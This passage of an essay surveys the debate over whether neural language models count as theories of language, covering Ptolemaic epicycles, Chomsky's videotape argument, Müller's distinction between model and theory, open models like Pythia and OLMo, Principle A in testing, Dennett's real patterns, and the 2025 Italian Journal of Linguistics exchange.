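in which each term is a point moving round a circle. The size of cₖ is the circle's radius, and *k* is the speed of rotation, negative for the opposite direction. With enough terms the sum comes as close as anyone likes to any continuous closed path, even a square. Start with a circle of radius 1. Add one of radius 1/9 that turns three times as fast in the opposite direction, and then one of radius 1/25 that turns five times as fast in the original direction. In a true square, a corner is 1.41 times as far from the centre as the middle of a side. One circle gives a ratio of 1, two circles give 1.25 and three give 1.36. Since circles could fit a square orbit, the fact that they fit a real one reveals little about why planets move as they do.

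Historians, however, reject the story that astronomers kept adding epicycles. Owen Gingerich recalculated the Alfonsine Tables, which European astronomers used in the late Middle Ages, and found that they used Ptolemy's original scheme, with one epicycle for each planet. Copernicus also used small epicycles, and his predictions were about as accurate as Ptolemy's. With one epicycle and a few other adjustable numbers, Ptolemy could not have fitted a square orbit, so his success depended on something real about how the planets move.

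In Ptolemy's model of Jupiter, the epicycle reproduces the effect of the Earth's orbit on what people see from the Earth. The radii he gave the epicycle and the larger circle that carries it, 11.5 and 60, therefore have the same ratio as the Earth's and Jupiter's distances from the Sun, 1 to 5.2. Ptolemy also had to assume, without giving a reason, that the epicycles of Mars, Jupiter and Saturn all keep in step with the Sun. In Copernicus's theory, this follows from the single fact that the Earth moves.

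Kodner and colleagues ask whether medieval astronomers would have arrived at a Sun-centred system if they had believed that Ptolemy's system already contained the right theory. It did contain part of that theory, in the ratio of two circles, and this favours Piantadosi. But the ratio explained nothing until someone proposed that the Earth moves, which supports Kodner and colleagues.

Neural networks, like a model with unlimited epicycles, can represent a very wide range of patterns. But researchers test language models on text outside the training set, much as astronomers could check Ptolemy's tables against later observations, whereas anyone can add circles until they match a path already on record. Success on new text shows that a model has found real regularities, but not that anyone knows what they are.

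### Chomsky's videotapes

Chomsky imagines replacing physicists with computers that analyse videotapes. The computers would predict better than physicists but understand less, lacking ideas such as frictionless planes. A computer that had watched a million stones fall outside the window could predict the next fall very accurately. A physicist with the formula d = ½gt² can calculate that a stone falls 4.9 metres in its first second on Earth and, using the Moon's weaker gravity, 0.8 metres there, where the computer has no tapes. Kodner and colleagues, who endorse Chomsky's argument, claim that linguistic theory can also make predictions beyond the observed data. From the principle that agreement depends on structure, linguists predict that languages nobody has yet described will lack certain kinds of agreement.

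Piantadosi argues that researchers have to simulate complex systems. He also replies that fitting a statistical model can itself be a way of building and comparing theories, as in the gravity example, and that Chomsky overlooks this. He adds that Galileo, whose name Chomsky gives to his method, cared a great deal about measurement and even tried to measure the speed of light. More recently, physicists have built a particle collider and a space telescope, for roughly ten billion dollars each, to test their theories against data.

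Peter Norvig, a computer scientist at Google, had already answered similar remarks by Chomsky. He reviewed recent scientific articles and prizes and judged that all of them focused more on modelling the world accurately than on providing insight, though all included some theory.

These replies are right that physicists take prediction seriously, but physicists build particle colliders to create conditions in which rival theories predict different results, not to record whatever happens outside a window. Minimal pairs serve the same purpose on a small scale. Chesi therefore holds that linguists don't need a "bigger corpus", because a few contrasts that test a particular assumption are worth more, and that they may provisionally set other facts aside as "data dust". The risk is that linguists never return to the inconvenient facts. Chesi himself complains that plainly incorrect generalisations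 pass from one peer-reviewed paper to the next.

Language models are also less passive than the videotapes, because researchers can change the training text and so ask about conditions that never occurred.

### Theories that nobody can grasp

Piantadosi suspects that his critics want theories to be intuitively comprehensible, and he thinks nature need not be. Probably no simple theory explains why IBM's shares reach a particular price, or why an oxygen molecule hits a particular spot on his eyeball. Each event has an immediate cause, such as a bid or a collision, but the chain of causes behind it soon becomes too tangled to follow. "Language might just be like that", he writes. He adds that physicists use quantum mechanics successfully although they find it deeply counterintuitive.

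Kodner and colleagues object to the stock market example because financial firms spend heavily to keep their predictions current and secret, which would be a poor model for science. They also note that the United States Federal Reserve still relies on economic theory. But these points concern how people use the models, and they do not rule out Piantadosi's possibility that some systems have no simple theory.

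Piantadosi's example of the oxygen molecule has a more serious weakness. Nobody can trace one molecule through a room, yet a short theory explains the air's pressure and temperature and predicts the molecules' typical speed. Similarly, the next word a person says may be as unpredictable as the molecule's path, while the rules of agreement are as simple as the gas laws. To show that grammar is beyond human understanding, Piantadosi would need to find a grammatical regularity that cannot be stated briefly. The explanations he favours for syntactic islands appeal to frequency, memory and discourse, all of which people can understand.

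Quantum mechanics does not help his case much either, because its equations are explicit, quite short and easy to apply, even though they are hard to picture. Each step in a language model is simple arithmetic, but it is hard to see what billions of steps achieve together.

Piantadosi also compares language models to models of hurricanes, whose makers adjust their assumptions until the predictions are as good as possible. "For hurricanes or pandemics, this is as rigorous as science gets", he writes. Kodner and colleagues answer that such models are tools and that the theory is the understanding of fluids behind them. Traditional weather models contain the equations of fluid motion, and forecasters tune only what the equations leave open, such as the effect of small clouds. In 2023 Google DeepMind reported that GraphCast, a neural network without those equations, beat the leading European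 forecasting system on 90% of 1,380 measures. Nobody concluded that fluid dynamics was wrong, and GraphCast itself depended on the theory, because it learned from weather records that scientists had reconstructed with the help of a physical model.

Chesi thinks that the two camps look for simplicity in different places. Connectionists, who build theories from neural networks, find it in the units and their connections, and Minimalists in abstract operations such as merge. He proposes to measure it instead, by counting the size of a theory. His example, from Chomsky, is a pair of grammars with the same number of rules and symbols:

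- Grammar 1: X → Y W B and X → Y W
- Grammar 2: X → B W Y and X → Y W

If Y is *read*, W is *a book* and B is *in the library*, both grammars generate *read a book*. Grammar 1 also generates *read a book in the library*, and Grammar 2 generates *in the library a book read*. Chomsky holds that only Grammar 1 provides a "genuine explanation", because it captures the fact that *in the library* is an optional addition. Chesi replies that Grammar 1 is already preferable on size, because its two rules can be combined into one, X → Y W (B), and Grammar 2's cannot.

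But the result depends on the notation. Brackets for optional elements shorten Grammar 1, and a symbol for reversing a string would shorten Grammar 2. To choose the notation, a linguist must first decide which patterns are natural in human languages.

Thomas Graf raised another problem, which Chesi accepts as a real risk. A measure of total length adds the size of the grammar to the length of the text as the grammar encodes it, and with a large text the size of the grammar hardly affects the total. If a network has a billion parameters of 16 bits each, a written grammar takes up a million bits, and the network encodes the text with one bit fewer per word, the grammar gives a far shorter total on the 50 million words a child might hear by the age of five. Beyond 16 billion words, the network gives the shorter total. Chesi proposes testing theories on carefully chosen contrasts instead of ever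 larger texts.

The models' opacity may also be temporary. In their reply of April 2026, Futrell and Mahowald reject what they call the "As Good As it Gets Assumption", the idea that the language model research of 2026 marks the limit of what the models can teach linguists. Researchers can already trace some grammatical information through a network, and each such result explains part of the model. As they describe more of it in words or equations, they will have less need to treat the model itself as the theory.

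### Which object would be the theory

Some researchers treat the trained language model itself as a theory. In 2024 the psychologists Ben Ambridge and Liam Blything compared a language model's output with students' judgments about which patterns particular verbs allow. Impressed by the match, they declared that "the model is the theory". Critics said that nobody knew what the model was doing, and Ambridge and Blything answered that thousands of lines of computer code set out every detail.

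The linguist Stefan Müller objects to both statements. In *Large Language Models*, Müller (2025) defines a theory as a set of descriptive and explanatory statements about some part of reality, and a model as an abstract representation of that part. He argues that people know what the code that trains a language model does, but not what the trained network does. The training code describes how to multiply and adjust numbers. He contrasts it with programs in which a linguist writes phrase-structure rules for a computer to apply. Those rules describe the structure of sentences, so such a program does express a theory of language.

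Müller then imagines a perfect replica of someone's brain. It would judge sentences just as the original does, but in his view it would be a masterpiece of engineering, not a theory of language. He also compares training a language model to running water over soil in a laboratory until it carves out valleys, which produces an example of a river system but not a theory of rivers.

The thought experiment counts against the claim that the model is the theory. It does not show that the model is useless, since scientists would learn a great deal from a brain they could take apart and put back together. Müller first calls such research irrelevant to linguistics, then withdraws the remark in a footnote. He allows that linguists can use models as tireless experimental subjects if they check the results on people. Resnik similarly considers language models good candidates for tools but rejects them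 as models of the mind.

Danny Fox and Roni Katzir give a different argument that language models "cannot be considered a scientific theory at all". They say the models lack properties of the best theories, such as the distinction between competence and performance. Müller replies that some versions of construction grammar also reject that distinction and are still theories, though he thinks they are wrong to reject it. His reply is sound, because only a theory can be wrong about language.

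Chesi argues that critics have focused on the trained model when they should have examined the architecture. He builds on Marco Baroni's idea that each architecture defines a space of possible grammars, from which training selects one. Chesi writes that no generative linguist would confuse an adult's grammar with the device that allowed the adult to acquire it.

The distinction between a trained model and the architecture and training procedure that produce it fits Chomsky's 1965 levels of adequacy well. A trained model could at best be descriptively adequate for the languages in its training text. An architecture together with its training procedure is a candidate for explanatory adequacy, because it takes in data and arrives at a grammar. Existing candidates fall short of explanatory adequacy, since networks trained on a child's amount of speech have not learned the rule for forming questions.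 The test still applies to them, as it does to generative theories.

Chesi and his colleagues modified a recurrent network for the 2024 BabyLM Challenge so that the step where it combines two vectors would work somewhat like merge. They compared several ways of doing this, and the version that predicted best barely reached the competition's baseline on BLiMP. Within groups of similar pairs, however, it chose the same kind of sentence, grammatical or ungrammatical, more than 80% of the time. Chesi argues that a model that gets 90% right on half of the phenomena and 10% right on the other half behaves more coherently than one that guesses, although both score 50%. He is right that the network follows some rule, but a crude rule about word order would produce the same consistency, so the result does not show that the network learned anything like merge.

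The principles behind the models' success are another candidate for a theory. Piantadosi suggests that these include reliance on probability, memorised constructions and a particular way of storing word meanings. Kodner and colleagues object that such properties are very general and that he gives no specifics. Even so, a statement such as "children learn grammar by predicting the next word and correcting their errors" is a theory in Müller's sense, because it is short and intelligible, and experiments on children could refute it. But it does little to explain why one construction is an island and another is not, which a theory of grammar would have to do.

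### Closed and open models

Kodner and colleagues also call language models a corporate product. Outsiders could not inspect GPT-4, as Milway had also observed, and did not know how often OpenAI updated it or what filters and manual corrections affected its answers. They compare trusting a company's account of its model to trusting a used-car dealer. They consider Meta's LLaMA 2 only a partial improvement because, although anyone could download it, Meta disclosed too little about the training data.

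Scientists need to be able to repeat each other's experiments, and this is a strong objection to using ChatGPT as evidence about language. In January 2024 OpenAI shut down the original GPT-3 models, so outsiders can no longer repeat the tests that linguists ran on them.

The objection does not apply to every language model. In 2023 the research group EleutherAI released Pythia, a set of 16 models with between 70 million and 12 billion parameters. EleutherAI presented their training text to all of them in the same order, and published the text along with 154 saved copies of each model from different points in training. In 2024 the Allen Institute for AI released OLMo's parameters and code, along with a training collection of three trillion tokens. Researchers can search such a collection for a test sentence, or follow how a model's grammar develops from one saved copy to the next. Chesi notes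 that many architectures and training sets are now openly available, and sees little excuse for linguists who do not try out their ideas on them.

Kodner and colleagues anticipated this answer and wrote that even a fully open model would not be a theory, because nobody would understand how it works. They are right that access is not the same as understanding, but researchers need access to a model to understand it.

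Openness also affects Piantadosi's original argument, which rests partly on the premise that nobody built the principles of generative grammar into the models. Anyone can check this for OLMo by reading the code and searching the training text for material that teaches grammar, whereas outsiders have to rely on what OpenAI says about ChatGPT.

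## Whether testing a language model requires a theory of grammar

Open code and training text let researchers look inside a model, but they still have to decide what to look for. Kodner and colleagues build their last argument on this:

1. To say whether a model's linguistic ability matches a human's, researchers must say what the human ability is.
2. That takes a theory of language.
3. Generative linguistics is such a theory.
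4. So generative linguistics will remain indispensable, whatever language models achieve.

They point out that the makers of test collections chose their sentence pairs because linguists had described the contrasts, and that researchers search networks for tree structures because linguists hold that sentences have them. Without linguistic theory, they write, the possibility of testing the models is "dead in the water".

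### Principle A and a list of sentences

Their example is Principle A, which Chomsky set out in 1981. It requires a reflexive pronoun to refer to the closest eligible noun. This rules out *I love herself*, because there is no noun that *herself* could match, and *I think she loves myself*, because *she* is closer than *I*.

"Closest" here refers to structure. An eligible noun must c-command the reflexive, which means roughly that the smallest phrase containing the noun and something else must also contain the reflexive. In *Mary's brother loves herself*, this phrase for *Mary* is *Mary's brother*. It does not contain *herself*, so *Mary* is not eligible. The table compares Principle A with two linear rules, which count pronouns as nouns.

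| Sentence | Speakers | Match the leftmost noun | Match the nearest earlier noun | Principle A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Mary loves herself* | good | good | good | good |
| *I think she loves myself* | bad | good | bad | bad |
| *Mary's brother loves herself* | bad | good | bad | bad |
| *The brother of Mary loves herself* | bad | bad | good | bad |
| *The sister of Tom loves herself* | good | good | bad | good |

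Each linear rule is wrong twice. A list of sentences like the first would not reveal this, and some of BLiMP's items for Principle A have that fault. Someone who knows the principle knows to put a misleading noun inside the subject. The principle also connects facts that a list would treat separately. According to Kodner and colleagues, Principle A relies on the same three notions as subject-verb agreement: hierarchical structure, features such as person and gender, and locality, the requirement that related words be close in the structure.

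But the theory can be wrong too. Many speakers accept *Tom said that a picture of himself was on sale*, although *Tom* is outside the clause that contains *himself*. The Mandarin reflexive *ziji* can also refer to someone in a higher clause. A test based on the simplest version of Principle A would mark these speakers wrong, so researchers also need speakers' judgments to check the theory.

### Whether judgments would be enough

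In 2017 Jey Han Lau, Alexander Clark and Shalom Lappin compared models with people without using any such principle. They used a program to translate English sentences into Norwegian, Spanish, Chinese or Japanese and back, which introduced all sorts of mistakes. People rated the resulting sentences, and the researchers measured how well language models' probabilities predicted the ratings. Kodner and colleagues cite the study because its results were mixed. But its method counts against their second premise, since it compares a model with people without a theory of what either knows.

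The method misses rare sentences. At the rate Boguraev and colleagues found for pseudoclefts (*What the man built was …*), a random sample of 1,000 English sentences has only about a 30% chance of containing any. Lan and colleagues could test parasitic gaps because linguists had already described them. Theory is therefore necessary for choosing informative sentences, but researchers can compare a model with people without it.

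Researchers also have to decide whether to compare a model with the grammar or with what people do. In sentences like *The keys to the cabinet are on the table*, the grammar allows only one form of the verb. Futrell and Mahowald report that people get such verbs right 85% of the time. GPT-2 preferred the right verb in every test sentence with a plural subject and in 79% of those with a singular one. Both people and GPT-2 fall short of the grammar, which is the only standard a theory of competence supplies, but GPT-2 does about as well as people do.

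Hao (2025), in *Generative linguistics, Large Language Models, and the social nature of scientific success*, argues that the two sides mean different things by linguistic knowledge. Generative linguists ask speakers whether a sentence is well formed, whereas a language model can only rank sentences by probability. This difference affects arguments about learning. A child who wrongly concludes that English allows some kind of sentence has to abandon that conclusion, and may need to be told it is wrong, but a model never has to, because it passes the test as long as it gives the bad sentence a lower probability than the good one.

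A sentence's probability differs from its grammaticality, but researchers can partly work around this. Hu and colleagues derived the conditions under which a difference in probability reflects grammar, and other researchers have trained probes that detect grammaticality better than probability does.

Hao also doubts that some tests are meaningful for models. A learner who forms questions by moving words might mistakenly produce *Will the subjects who act as controls will be paid?* Most language models do not work by moving words, so Hao thinks we learn nothing when a model avoids this mistake. Yet when Yedetore and colleagues had networks turn statements into questions, the networks tended towards mistakes of this kind. A test can thus reveal something about a learner even if it comes from a theory that does not describe how the learner works.

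### Which theory

The step from "a theory" to "generative linguistics" is the weakest in the argument, because other frameworks can account for reflexives. Dependency grammar, whose modern form goes back to the French linguist Lucien Tesnière, has no phrases and links words directly. It can require a reflexive and its antecedent to depend on the same verb. In *I think she loves myself*, *she* and *myself* depend on *loves*, while *I* depends on *think*. In *Mary's brother*, *Mary* depends on *brother*. This condition gives the right answer for all five sentences in the table.

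Construction grammar describes a language as a stock of learned patterns that pair form with meaning. A pattern with slots for a subject, a verb and a reflexive that matches the subject also gets all five right. Usage-based linguists, who trace grammar to repeated experience of language, can add a reason for the pattern. People act on others more often than on themselves, so marking the unusual case helps listeners.

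A researcher could therefore have built the test from any of these theories. Hewitt and Manning, whose probes Kodner and colleagues cite as an example of research guided by linguistic theory, looked for dependency trees. Unlike the linear rules, these theories all have some notion of a subject that may contain other nouns.

The choice of theory matters more in harder cases. In 1992 Carl Pollard and Ivan Sag, who developed head-driven phrase structure grammar (HPSG), defined the condition on reflexives using a ranked list of each word's arguments instead of a tree. Their version exempts the reflexive in *a picture of himself*, so it allows the sentence about Tom that the simple Principle A excludes. A tester has to choose which version to score the model against, and only speakers' judgments can justify the choice.

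Kodner and colleagues avoid some of this difficulty by defending generative linguistics "broadly construed". Ramchand (2025), in a reply to Chesi, likewise warns against equating generative linguistics with Chomsky's approach. Ramchand counts HPSG and lexical functional grammar as branches of it and notes that both have long been highly formal. On this reading, the third premise is plausible, but it no longer defends the mainstream Chomskyan theories that Piantadosi attacked under the name *generative*. If "generative linguistics" also covers dependency and construction grammar, it means little more than "linguistics". If it excludes them, it provides one suitable theory among several, which does not make it indispensable.

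Generative linguists can still claim credit for finding the contrasts. Chesi writes that all the items in SyntaxGym and BLiMP come from generative publications. This is a strong argument that the tradition has been useful, and a reason to expect it to find more contrasts. But once linguists have published a contrast, anyone can use it, whatever theory they hold.

### Real Patterns

Futrell and Mahowald agree that anyone who wants to understand language, in a brain or a model, must use linguistic constructs "or else reinvent them". Their own experiments on networks relied on constructs such as filler-gap dependencies, case marking and the dative alternation (*give Mary a book* and *give a book to Mary*). They reject the suspicion of some AI researchers that complex behaviour has no explanation people could understand. They quote Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who reasoned in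 2018 that if simple rules could tell whether an image contains a pedestrian, people would have solved the problem long ago.

But a construct such as "subject" may correspond only roughly to the processes that make a model's verbs agree. Futrell and Mahowald hold that subjects are still real, as examples of what the philosopher Daniel Dennett called real patterns. Such a pattern gives a compressed description that supports predictions. Dennett imagined aliens who could predict all human behaviour from atomic physics but had no concept of belief or desire. They would know that a clump of atoms was going to move towards a coffee shop, but not that the person wanted coffee. Their theory would be accurate but very cumbersome, and they could not generalise from one customer to the next.

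Suppose a model chooses between a singular and a plural verb in 1,000 sentences. Listing its choices takes 1,000 bits. If the rule "agree with the subject" correctly predicts 980 of them, specifying the 20 exceptions takes only about 138 bits. The rule and its exceptions are then a shorter description than the list, as long as the rule takes fewer than about 860 bits to state. So the pattern is real in Dennett's sense, even though the model does not apply the rule exactly.

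Futrell and Mahowald's reply summarises two objections from the philosophers Ryan Nefdt and James Ladyman. One is that the account may be backwards. In the Game of Life, complex patterns emerge from simple fixed rules that switch cells in a grid on and off, whereas Futrell and Mahowald put a neat theory on top of a messy mechanism. They answer that beliefs are a better comparison. People believe that the moon is not made of cheese without ever having thought about it, so probably nothing in the head consistently corresponds to a belief, but the concept of belief still helps to predict what people do.

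A higher-level description can be useful even when the rules beneath it are simple, so the Game of Life does not really count against such descriptions. One of its patterns, the five-cell glider, moves one cell diagonally every four steps. Predicting the glider's position from this fact takes far less work than applying the rules to every cell.

Nefdt and Ladyman's other, more serious objection is about whether the patterns are in the language or in the head. Any system that writes good English will produce text in which verbs agree with subjects. If the pattern belongs to the language, finding it in a model's output is not evidence about minds. Futrell and Mahowald reply that a pattern can be explanatory without corresponding neatly to any one mechanism. This defence based on real patterns justifies using the constructs, but it doesn't support generative linguists' further claim that a grammar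 is part of a speaker's mind.

Evidence about a model's mechanisms could help. Raphaël Millière, another commentator, thinks Futrell and Mahowald undersell the methods for tracing how a model solves a linguistic task. Futrell and Mahowald like these methods but expect less clear-cut answers than he does, and they doubt that brains contain neat algorithms either.

### Which tradition the models favour

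In their original article, Futrell and Mahowald called language models proofs of concept for gradient, usage-based approaches, though they denied that the models' success clearly supported or refuted any one tradition. They relied partly on history. In 1955 Zellig Harris, Chomsky's teacher, proposed finding the boundaries between parts of words from statistics on which sounds follow which, an idea related to how developers now split text into tokens. Jeffrey Elman, who designed an influential recurrent network in 1990, had a doctorate in linguistics. Generative grammar's greatest influence on engineering was in the design of programming languages.

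Futrell and Mahowald compare generative linguistics with the theoretical physics of the early nineteenth century, which focused on fundamental mechanics and was of little use to people building steam engines. Sadi Carnot's practical study of those engines led to the concept of entropy, which some physicists now consider more fundamental than matter. Futrell and Mahowald think ideas from language models could transform linguistics in a similar way.

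In *Not-So-Strange Love*, McCoy objects that networks can embody generative theories just as well. His evidence includes a network he and his colleagues trained on syllable patterns, and later work that gave networks a similar bias for syntax. The theory behind the syllable experiment, Optimality Theory, forbids languages that the network could still learn. McCoy suggests that both descriptions can be right, with the theory as an idealised account of the problem and the network as the gradient system that solves it. He adds that Optimality Theory was itself inspired by neural networks.

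These experiments show that a network can acquire generative biases if researchers train it to. McCoy leaves open whether commercial models have acquired any on their own. He mentions computer code as a possible source, since it is highly structured and is part of their training text.

Alessandro Lenci and his colleague Capone took the opposite side in their commentary, calling the models "the most advanced product of distributional semantics", which studies words through their contexts. Futrell and Mahowald accept both positions in their 2026 reply, but insist that the models' success is not in itself a success for generative linguistics. They lean towards the distributional side because the models have largely overcome its old weakness in combining words into larger structures.

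These positions are compatible because they answer different questions. The models show that a learner working from the distribution of words can learn a great deal, as distributional linguists hoped. The grammar it learns may still resemble the one generative linguists describe. Ramchand argues for this reading. In Ramchand's view, the models confirm Chomsky's claim that statistics over words are not enough, because they predict better once they sort words into classes and build syntax around them. Chesi's closing article, *A Conclusive Remark*, also concludes that the models support several key intuitions of generative linguistics.

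Support from usage-based linguists is not unanimous either. Bastian Bunzeck and colleagues objected that the models are not truly usage-based because they find patterns in text without interacting with anyone. Futrell and Mahowald have some sympathy with this objection and expect that training models through interaction will address it.

Bolhuis and colleagues reject the whole discussion, calling the models "useless for linguistics". They argue that language is a mental system that builds hierarchical structures of thought, whereas the models analyse strings of words by probability. They see nothing new in this kind of analysis, since the Russian mathematician Andrey Markov analysed the order of vowels and consonants in Pushkin's *Eugene Onegin* in 1913.

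Probability and hierarchy are compatible. In a small grammar, for example, a noun phrase might be either a single noun, with probability 0.8, or a noun followed by a relative clause, with probability 0.2. The relative clause contains another noun phrase with the same two options. *Mice* then has a structural probability of 0.8, *mice that cats chase* 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, and *mice that cats that dogs fear chase* 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.032. The grammar is probabilistic, and it nests phrases without limit. Experiments are needed to find out whether a particular model does anything similar, and the causal experiments on fillers and gaps suggest that some do.

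Other commentators distrusted the middle position. Howitt and Lidz wrote that Futrell and Mahowald present their view as moderate while siding "aggressively" with people who think the models make linguistic theory unnecessary. Rawski and Heinz called their centrism an illusion. The original article opens with Norm, a formal linguist, having lunch with Claudette, an engineer, and Rawski and Heinz wrote that by the end "Norm is on the menu". Futrell and Mahowald's respect for linguistic theory is sincere, as their use of its constructs shows. But the critics are right that Futrell and Mahowald take a side on one point. They think the models weaken the idea, central to Chomsky's programme, that hard restrictions on learners explain why languages are alike.

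### The debate in the Italian Journal of Linguistics

In 2025 the *Italian Journal of Linguistics* published a parallel debate about whether generative linguists can meet their own standards. Chesi opened it by describing a 2013 meeting in Pavia, where leading generative linguists tried to list open problems in syntax, as David Hilbert had done for mathematics. After 16 talks, they could not state the problems within one consistent framework, because the solution to one often relied on assumptions incompatible with the solution to another.

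Chesi blames the vagueness of Minimalism. For example, an unrestricted merge that can build *[Alice [scolds Bill]]* can also build *[scolds [Alice Bill]]*, so the theory needs explicit constraints to exclude the second. Parts of the theory also conflict. People can say *I saw a picture yesterday of the museum*, but *I saw the best picture yesterday of the museum* sounds odd. A successful analysis attributes the difference to an operation that, in the standard Minimalist model, affects only meaning and so should not influence word order.

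Chesi proposes that generative linguists fully formalise their theories and evaluate them on a shared set of crucial contrasts. A theory should generate all the grammatical sentences of a language and no others. He agrees with Piantadosi that mainstream Minimalism can't currently compete on a collection like SyntaxGym, which has 39 test suites and roughly 4,000 sentences drawn from the generative tradition. Minimalism's advantage is its small size. Chesi's own Minimalist grammar, including an English vocabulary, takes up 177 kilobytes when compressed, while GPT-3 takes up about 350 gigabytes, roughly two million times as much. But the standard implementations of Minimalism give only yes-or-no judgments and cover far fewer sentences, so linguists can't yet run the theory on the whole collection.

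Hao replied that the crisis is social rather than intellectual. OpenAI showed in 2019 what its models could write, but Piantadosi declared Chomsky's approach refuted only in 2023, after ChatGPT's commercial success. Hao thinks generative linguists write mainly for each other and need to give outsiders a stake in their work. Some of the rigour Chesi wants already exists because outsiders had a use for it. The most detailed formal grammars are collections of thousands of sentences analysed in HPSG, Minimalist grammar and other frameworks. Computational linguists built them for practical language technology.

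Hao also regards the two sides as incommensurable, meaning that their concepts and methods differ too much for either to win by argument. That goes too far, because both sides accept that children form questions by the hierarchical rule, and both can check whether a network trained on as much speech as a child hears does the same.

Ramchand agreed that Minimalism needs better formalisation but wanted more, because a complete formal grammar would still predict only which sentences are grammatical. To explain anything about the mind, linguists also need theories of how people use a grammar when they speak, listen and learn, so that reading times or brain recordings could be evidence against the grammar. In Ramchand's view, generative linguists have put much effort into arguing that they should not have to provide such theories. Ramchand also warned against "dataism", which means treating the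 patterns in the data as the thing to explain. Comparing a grammar and a language model on a shared benchmark does not make both of them theories.

Thomas Graf had a related worry that benchmarks would draw support towards already popular theories and reward accuracy on common structures, while linguists often learn most from rare ones. In his closing article, Chesi accepted these risks but maintained that linguists need some agreed set of contrasts, whether they call it a benchmark or a list of textbook examples. He also saw a disadvantage in staying away from competitions such as the BabyLM Challenge, where only two of the 29 papers in the 2024 proceedings mentioned a generative approach.
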